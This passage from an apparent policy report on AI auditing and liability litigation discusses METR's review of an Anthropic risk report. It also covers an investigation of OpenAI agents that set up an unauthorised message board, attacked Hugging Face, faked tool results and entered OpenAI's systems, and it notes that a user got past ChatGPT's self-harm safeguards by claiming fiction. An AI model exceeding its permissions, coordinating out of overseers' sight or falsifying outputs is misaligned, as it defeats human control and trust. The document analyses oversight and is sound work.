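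METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) explains how that claim came about. Five of the 16 initially gave answers that implied a higher risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was 15 answers below the threshold and one missing. METR (2026) lists this as a significant problem in its original review, because Anthropic counted a missing response as a negative one.

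The question itself was a more serious weakness. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so if all 15 employees had put the chance at 40%, their answers would still have counted as evidence of low risk. The survey also told staff that it would help the company rule the ability in or out, and a heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". An auditor who had only the totals would have missed these problems.

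METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied heavily on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating dangerous research. Its review is a good example of judging a conclusion separately from the evidence offered for it, which can be inadequate even when the conclusion is right.

The review also had limits. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and did not assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold other evidence. Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR published both its original review and a version that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers can still see the mistake. METR began work on 6 March and published on 8 May, long after Opus 4.6 went on sale, so the review could improve the record but not affect the original release.

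According to GovAI, Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the model is "highly capable", which is a very high bar, and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not done so.

For that report, Anthropic got a review from one of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* says the company gave the model, Mythos 5, access to internal messages, documents and code. Few outsiders get access that broad. But Anthropic made the model, so its opinion can't replace an independent one. Such a review would be more useful for finding documents for a human auditor to check.

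METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving. The article also reports that METR now wants developers to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's investigation.

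### The Hugging Face investigation

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 led to an investigation of this kind. OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to study how its agents had behaved. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their access and its limits in unusual detail. They published it on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own account. Their report is 91 pages long and OpenAI's is 37, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

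The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the main model involved, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident.

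OpenAI's staff established from these records that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' reasoning suggested that they were mainly trying to learn how the software scoring their test worked. About 95% of those involved were instances of an experimental research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol. The staff could not have learned most of this from test scores, because it depended on what the agents had written to themselves and one another.

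The investigators' first data was much less complete. OpenAI gave them about 80 transcripts, then another 200 or so later that week, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That was a reasonable way to find the attackers, but a poor basis for estimating how many agents took part or what the others were doing. During the second visit, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. The result suggested that their transcripts covered only a minority of the activity. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and put the share at roughly 30%.

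For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for every agent that had touched the board and supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. The investigators repeated their check on 100 new messages. They traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, linked most of the rest to a particular agent, and found no author for one. By the earlier calculation, one message in 100 with no known author gives 95% confidence that agents outside the set wrote less than about 4.7% of the messages. Many transcripts also had small pieces missing, so Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a little over 90% of the activity on the board between 7 and 13 July.

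At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool results that the agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July. By 19 July, agents had gained enough control of a system that held the board to make deletions feasible. The investigators thought significant tampering was unlikely, but an outside copy of the hash from 13 July would have been firmer evidence than their judgement.

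The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although instances of that model had taken part in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the investigators did not notice for some time. In one case, it overlooked a large amount of data. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was studying. The investigators checked what they could by hand and said they could not rule out deliberate deception.

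OpenAI had limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July and to seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. The investigators did not examine earlier message boards, which had existed since May, or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. They also did not assess the company's safeguards, its response or how training had produced the behaviour. Their report is therefore strong evidence about one week of agent activity, but it can't settle California's allegation that OpenAI ignored earlier warning signs. An auditor would need the decision records and messages from May and June to do that.

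OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report and limited the report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. Wijk and colleagues say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. In a comment on the version posted to the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader called the terms "extremely restrictive" and wanted investigators to have the access and editorial freedom that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a crash. That is a sensible goal for serious incidents. But the investigators got much better second and third sets of data by asking for them, and a hostile inquiry might have taken months to obtain the same data in court.

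### How audits fail

An auditor can't rely on the statistics of random sampling when the developer picks the sample. Suppose 60 of Heron's 612 runs are faulty, nearly 10%, and the company gives the auditor 59 runs from the other 552, calling them representative. She will find no faults and may report 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all the runs are faulty. This can happen without dishonesty, because staff naturally offer the runs whose files are complete and easy to explain.

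Auditors also have reasons to please whoever pays them. In a study published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues measured this in an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and those firms often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the change in payment alone.

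Refusing fees removes only part of the pressure on an auditor. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being shut out of future audits.

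Even established audit professions often do inadequate work. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States. In 46% of the audits it reviewed in 2023, and 39% in 2024, it found that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. Still, AI auditing has neither a comparable inspector nor decades of agreed standards, so its early failure rate could easily be higher. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body to oversee AI auditors.

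Complete paperwork is also easy to mistake for safety. In a 2012 study, Shauna Levy and colleagues watched 142 operations at a children's hospital where staff were supposed to complete a safety checklist before the first incision. The hospital's records showed that staff had done so every time, but the observers never saw them complete every item. The auditor of Heron would make the same mistake if she only counted signed forms, so she also reads transcripts, repeats tests and talks to Berg.

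Finally, a company may accept an audit's findings and change very little. In medicine, clinical audit means measuring doctors' work against a standard and telling them the results. A 2012 Cochrane review of 140 trials found that it typically raised compliance with the desired practice by about four percentage points. The effect tended to be larger when the feedback came from a supervisor or colleague, was given more than once, and included explicit targets and a plan. Heron's auditor should therefore assign each finding an owner and a deadline, and return six months later to draw a new sample.

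## Using the record in lawsuits against AI developers

Heron's auditor can tell the developer what to fix but can't compensate anyone the model has harmed. Suppose the criminal who used Heron was an ordinary customer, and his attack on 20 April 2027 shut down the hospital's computers for two days. A woman who had just had a stroke arrived that morning. Doctors could not open her brain scan for three hours, and she lost the ability to speak. She sues the developer, and her lawyer asks for the record of the network test and every decision record on Heron's release.

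### What the patient must prove

To win a negligence claim, the patient must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. The developer might argue that it owed her no duty because she never used Heron. In California, people are generally responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an AI bill. Courts can make exceptions, and the developer would probably ask for one because a stranger's crime came between its conduct and her injury.

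She could also claim that Heron was a defective product. A careful company can lose such a claim because the court mainly judges the product. California has two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a suit over a teenager's suicide, relies on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article. The second test weighs the design's risks against its benefits. Once the claimant shows that the design helped cause her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks, which is difficult without records. A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn of a danger it knew about or could have discovered.

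American courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product. Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* describes a federal case in Florida against the chatbot app Character.AI as a sign that this is changing.

The table shows how each side might use the Heron records.

| Issue | Relevant entries | The patient's argument | The developer's argument |
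|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | The question the network test asked | The developer tested for break-ins, so it foresaw them | Testing for a crime does not make a company responsible for every criminal |
| Breach | Berg's objection, the conditions and the nine reruns | Hallam knew the score might reach 20% and still opened access | She limited access first and dealt with the objection |
| Causation | Test transcripts and the criminal's own chats | Heron found the weakness that let him in | A free tool would have found it too |
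| Defective design | Tests of the stronger filter | The filter existed and would have stopped him | It would also have blocked hospitals' own security staff |
| Failure to warn | The system card and the internal test report | The public never learned about the crashes | The card published the interval and explained the crashes |

Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already have some legal force in the United States, because courts can use a published standard to decide what was reasonable. A decision record that cites the standard the company followed, and explains any departure from it, may give a court a starting point for judging whether the company acted reasonably.

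### A warning and the response to it

In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. A party is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose that waiting another week before opening Heron to everyone would have cost $3 million in sales and cut the chance of a $500 million disaster by one percentage point. The expected saving is $5 million, so a careful company would have waited. Juries rarely do this sum, and nobody really knows P for a new model. But Hallam wrote on 10 March that a short delay "costs us little", which gives the patient's lawyer good evidence about B.

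Berg's objection also helps the patient, since it proves that Hallam knew about the crashes. Its effect on the jury depends on what happened next. Suppose Berg finished the reruns by 16 March and the agent passed two of the nine, bringing its total to 33 out of 200, or 16.5%. Hallam then read the result, explained in a new record why the ordinary filter was enough, and widened access. The patient can still argue that the framework's threshold was too high, but she will struggle to portray Hallam as careless.

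If nobody had rerun the nine tasks and Hallam had opened access on 6 April anyway, Berg's entry would have hurt the developer in court. It might even have supported punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the defendant. California allows them if there is clear and convincing evidence of, for example, a conscious disregard for other people's safety.

A company's own safety records can badly damage its defence in court, as a case about the Ford Pinto shows. In 1972, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw was severely burned when another car hit the Pinto he was riding in and its fuel tank caught fire. The jury heard that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger and that possible fixes would have cost little. It awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million. A California appeal court upheld the reduced award in 1981. The records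 were so damaging because Ford had known about the danger and sold the car without the fixes.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

If the hospital were in Lyon, the patient could rely on the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It expressly counts software as a product and covers products that first go on the EU market on or after 9 December 2026, so it would cover Heron but not GPT-4o as OpenAI released it in 2024. Individuals can claim for death, personal injury, recognised psychological harm and certain losses of property or data. Organisations cannot claim, so the hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of its ruined computers.

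Under Article 9, if the patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets. The judge can also require the developer to present the evidence in an easily understood form. This could help her avoid the problem in *Peck*, where the patient obtained an audit trail he could not use. Article 9 will matter most in countries where litigants have traditionally had little right to see the other side's files.

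Under Article 10, the patient must normally prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the developer fails to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9, the court presumes that Heron was defective. Unlike American federal courts, it doesn't have to find that the developer meant to hide anything. The court also presumes a defect if Heron did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. The developer can rebut each presumption.

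A developer that never wrote a decision record could say that it has nothing at its disposal to disclose. But if the patient shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for her to prove even after disclosure, the court must presume it. The developer would then have to rebut the presumption without a decision record. Judges will probably disagree for years about what counts as excessively difficult.

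The developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. This test is objective, so the developer's own ignorance is not enough. If nine reruns would have revealed Heron's ability, the defence fails. Member states can also remove this defence for some products. The criminal's part in the attack would not reduce what the developer owes, because Article 13 rules out a reduction when a defect and a third party both caused the damage.

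A product is also not defective merely because a better one exists. According to Mondaq's *No Duty To Innovate*, California's Supreme Court similarly held that the drug company Gilead was not liable for delaying a safer HIV drug when the plaintiffs accepted that the existing one was not defective. The court worried that hindsight would replace the company's judgement at the time. A note that a safer version of Heron would be ready by June should not be enough for the patient to win.

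The directive takes effect through national law, which member states had to pass by 9 December 2026. Germany's cabinet, for example, approved a bill in December 2025 to replace the country's product liability act. If a country misses the deadline, the patient generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. She would have to rely on the older national law, which judges should interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

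### Lost messages in American courts

US federal courts deal with lost electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Suppose Hallam and her head of sales discussed the reruns in a chat on 5 April, and the company's software deleted it after 30 days, on 5 May, when the attack had been in the news for two weeks.

The judge first decides whether the developer should have expected a lawsuit by 5 May. If so, it had a duty to take reasonable steps to save the chat. The judge then asks whether another copy exists, perhaps on the head of sales's phone. If the chat is gone for good because the developer did not take those steps, and its loss harms the patient's case, the judge can order measures "no greater than necessary" to repair the harm, such as letting her lawyer tell the jury about the deletion.

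A judge can impose the severe sanctions only if the developer intended to deprive the patient of the evidence. The judge can then presume that the chat was unfavourable to the developer, tell the jury that it may or must presume this, or decide the case against the developer. These sanctions don't apply to a developer that simply forgot to switch off deletion.

Rule 37(e) covers only information that was created and then lost, so it does not apply if Hallam and her head of sales talked by phone and wrote nothing down. According to the rule's official notes, a separate legal duty to keep a document also does not necessarily create a duty to keep it for a lawsuit. A law requiring decision records should therefore state what a court must presume if a record is missing, as Florida's Supreme Court did for operative reports in *Valcin*. State courts have their own rules, which will govern most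 of the current cases against OpenAI.

### California's clause on audits

A developer sued over harm from AI will want the jury to know that it commissioned an audit. Under SB 813, which California's governor signed on 9 September 2026, the fact that an audit followed a state-identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a lawsuit. A law-firm guide on Mondaq (2026) says the exact meaning is unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

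The bill was originally much more generous to developers. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces its successive versions, shows that certification by an approved private body would first have been an affirmative defence to liability. In the Heron case, a valid certificate could have defeated the patient's claim. Under a later version, a certified developer would only have been presumed to have taken reasonable care, and the patient would have had to prove otherwise. Under the version that passed, the jury can weigh an audit alongside the other evidence.

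The earlier versions required the certificate to be in force when the injury occurred. The final clause does not, so Heron's developer could offer its early 2028 audit as evidence in a case about April 2027. That audit might show that the records were reliable, but it could not have influenced Hallam. The clause also mentions only that an audit took place, but the patient will want the jury to read the findings, particularly the one about the unlogged test on 9 March.

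No audit can qualify until California identifies the standards. The act gave the state until January 2028 to set the criteria for recognised auditors, and the governor later ordered officials to publish them by 1 May 2027.

### The cases so far

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. *Objection*, a critical commentary by the public defender Orlins, describes their complaint, which claims that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. OpenAI answered that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, and that he had evaded its safeguards by saying he was developing a fictional character.

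Both sides are relying on the same conversations. OpenAI's system flagged many of the messages as dangerous, but the flags don't show that an employee saw them. To judge how careful OpenAI was, a court would need to know what the company intended to happen when a message was flagged with 90% confidence, how many false alarms it had measured in tests, and who decided that a flagged conversation could continue. A decision record for the monitoring system would contain those answers. The parents also point to a change in February 2025, when, according to Orlins, OpenAI removed self-harm from its published list of content the chatbot could not engage with. OpenAI's reasons for that change would be equally important evidence.

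Other complaints concern testing before release. IBTimes UK reports allegations from November 2025 that Altman moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat a Google announcement, and that OpenAI's preparedness team later said the process had been "squeezed". That could mean that testers worked long hours or that they never ran some tests. Comparing the log of completed runs with a plan that gave a date for each test would show which it was.

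National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge ordered 12 cases to be coordinated in February 2026. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists *Raine* among them. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) says that the judge paused the cases until a trial judge took over. *Case Update*, by Tech Justice Law, a group on the plaintiffs' side, says that the judge found that the cases share questions of law and fact. Coordination should make the test records easier to obtain, because OpenAI can produce them once for all the families.

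State governments have also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints from eight states, dated 14 October, which accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and releasing insufficiently tested models. Iowa added a separate claim about tests of autonomous agents. Texas sued the same month (*Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*, Law360), and Oregon filed a $2 billion suit on 17 November (*OpenAI Hit With $2B Suit From Ore. Over Kid Safety Concerns*, Konnath, 2026). Including Florida and California, at least twelve states have sued. British Columbia has sued over the Tumbler Ridge shooting (*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public*, Khaleej Times, 2026).

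Unlike the families' cases, California's suit over the Hugging Face attack alleges a public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) notes that no court has tested the state's allegations.

| Case | Allegation | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *Raine v. OpenAI*, California state court | The chatbot kept engaging after hundreds of flags | Part of the coordinated cases; no reported finding on liability |
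| *Carrier v. OpenAI*, California state court | Altman cut months of tests to a week | No reported finding on liability |
| Soelberg suit against OpenAI, federal court in California | ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself | The judge refused in April to dismiss or pause it; no reported finding on liability |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, federal court in Florida | A chatbot app's design contributed to a boy's death | Product claims survived an early challenge in 2025; the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
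| Tumbler Ridge suits, federal court in California | OpenAI officials rejected advice to alert the authorities | The judge has ordered most of the killer's chats made public; liability undecided |
| State suits against OpenAI | Misleading safety claims, weak testing or poorly controlled agents | Recent filings; no reported finding on liability |

The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. For example, Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge in the Soelberg case let the suit continue because the parallel state cases would not resolve all its claims. He did not decide whether ChatGPT was defective. When a judge refuses to dismiss a complaint early, it usually means only that the plaintiff could win if the allegations are true.

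### Do people write less when a court may read it?

Developers can object that cases like these discourage employees from speaking openly. If Berg knows that a plaintiff's lawyer may read his objection aloud in court, he might mention it in conversation instead of recording it, and Hallam might never get a proper chance to consider it.

Google's conduct is good evidence that a company may avoid keeping records that could be used against it in court. Its chat software deleted many messages after 24 hours unless an employee chose to keep them, and Google left that choice to employees even after Epic Games sued over Google's app store. Judge James Donato found in 2023 that Google had intended to keep evidence out of the litigation. At trial he told the jurors they could infer that the deleted chats would have hurt Google, and they found for Epic. In a separate case about internet search, Judge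 Amit Mehta wrote in 2024 of "the lengths to which Google goes to avoid creating a paper trail", although he imposed no sanctions.

Those chats concerned competition, but a company could treat safety discussions the same way. The Epic case also suggests that pressure from a court can change a company's practices, since Google changed the setting for the employees involved during the dispute.

The allegations about Meta are closer to safety research. In September 2025, two former researchers told a US Senate subcommittee that Meta's lawyers had screened, altered or blocked research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta called this a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on such subjects since 2022. The following month, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that legal privilege did not protect some messages in which, she found, company lawyers had advised researchers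 to limit or remove findings. Meta said these were ordinary legal discussions and that nobody had destroyed any findings. It settled with state attorneys general in August 2026, so a trial may never resolve the dispute.

Companies also have reason to fear juries. In 2000 the economist Kip Viscusi published an experiment in which nearly 500 people acted as jurors in cases about dangerous cars. They were no more lenient towards a carmaker that had carefully compared the cost of a repair with the lives it would save. They also tended to award more when the company had placed a higher value on each life, even though a higher value should make a company more careful. The experiment used short written scenarios, without lawyers or deliberation, but an executive who read the study might reasonably leave such calculations out of her decision record.

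Hospitals' internal reviews of doctors' work offer a test of whether legal protection makes people franker. Every US state protects these reviews to some extent. In 1999 the lawyer Susan Scheutzow compared states and found that those with stronger protection did not have more disciplinary action against doctors. Disciplinary action is a crude measure of how frankly reviewers speak, but if protection had made them much franker, it would probably have led to more disciplinary action.

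Evidence from hospital incident reporting supports the same conclusion. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospital staff had not entered 86% of harmful events in their internal reporting systems. In most of these cases, staff had not recognised the event as reportable. A 2006 Australian survey found that doctors' most common reasons for not reporting were a lack of feedback and a long form. People may hesitate to admit fear in a survey, but a shorter form and a reply from someone in charge are inexpensive improvements that need no new law.

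There is some evidence that openness can reduce lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation in 2001. According to a 2010 study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues, monthly claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits. The study had no comparison group, and claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan too. Kierans and colleagues cite interviews with judges, lawyers and insurers suggesting that a nuclear company can lower its liability by documenting well how it manages risk. This is informed opinion, and nobody has measured the effect for AI developers.

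Fear of lawsuits probably makes some employees write less, especially in casual messages. But the medical evidence gives little reason to think that secrecy alone would make them write much more.

### Protecting candour, and what it costs

| Approach | Who favours it | What the patient might lose |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer-client privilege | Companies and their lawyers | Candid legal advice about the release, though not the test results |
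| Protected safety reviews | In medicine, hospitals' and doctors' associations | Perhaps the best analysis of why the harm happened |
| Safe harbour for certified developers | The sponsor of SB 813, in its early form | Her whole claim, or a fair chance of proving it |
| Safe harbour for auditors and researchers | Brundage and colleagues | Little, if it does not also protect the developer |
| Duty to record, with a presumption if the record is missing | EU lawmakers have adopted parts of this approach | Little directly, though staff may write empty entries |

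Lawyer-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, but not the facts in them. If Berg emails a list of the crashes to a company lawyer, the patient can't demand the email, but she can still learn about the crashes from the test log. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

*In re Capital One* (2020) concerned the limits of that second rule. After a hacker stole data on about 100 million Americans from the bank, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued and asked for Mandiant's report. A federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over, and a district judge agreed. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant for similar work, and would have needed much the same report even without a lawsuit. It had also shared the report with about 50 employees, four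 regulators and an accounting firm.

An AI developer can't expect to make a routine safety evaluation privileged by sending it through the legal department. Privilege can also hurt Hallam, which can't easily tell the jury that lawyers approved the release while refusing to reveal what they said.

A 2005 federal law protects analyses of errors that hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations. Patients generally can't use those analyses in court, though they still have access to their original medical records. An analysis may include information the medical record lacks, such as why nobody answered the nurse's call. Florida's voters objected to this kind of secrecy in 2004 and gave patients a constitutional right to hospitals' records of harmful incidents. Lawyers who represent injured people strongly supported the change.

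Injured people can lose the most from safe harbours. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit, as the bill's sponsor. Supporters of the early version could argue that protection from lawsuits would encourage developers to submit to outside checks. But a certificate might cover the tests and not the decision to open access on 6 April, and the patient would bear the loss from that mistake. Kierans and colleagues point to another model, the cap on American nuclear operators' liability, which helps victims get paid quickly. They acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the damage itself, so victims could be left with losses above it.

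Brundage and colleagues propose a much narrower safe harbour that would protect good-faith auditors and safety researchers who follow best practice. They want it to avoid leaving a gap in liability. With this protection, an auditor who finds a dangerous flaw would have less reason to fear a lawsuit from the developer.

A duty to record is the fairest starting point for the patient, if it comes with a presumption against a developer that can't produce the record. Lawmakers could combine it with limited protection for what staff write after an accident about preventing another. Denmark did something similar for air traffic controllers in 2001, when it made reporting compulsory, confidential and free from punishment, and reports rose sharply. Under such a rule, the patient's lawyer could read Berg's objection, the results of the reruns and Hallam's reasons. She could not use a frank staff discussion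 in May about how to stop the next attack, unless it was the only source of some fact about what happened in April.
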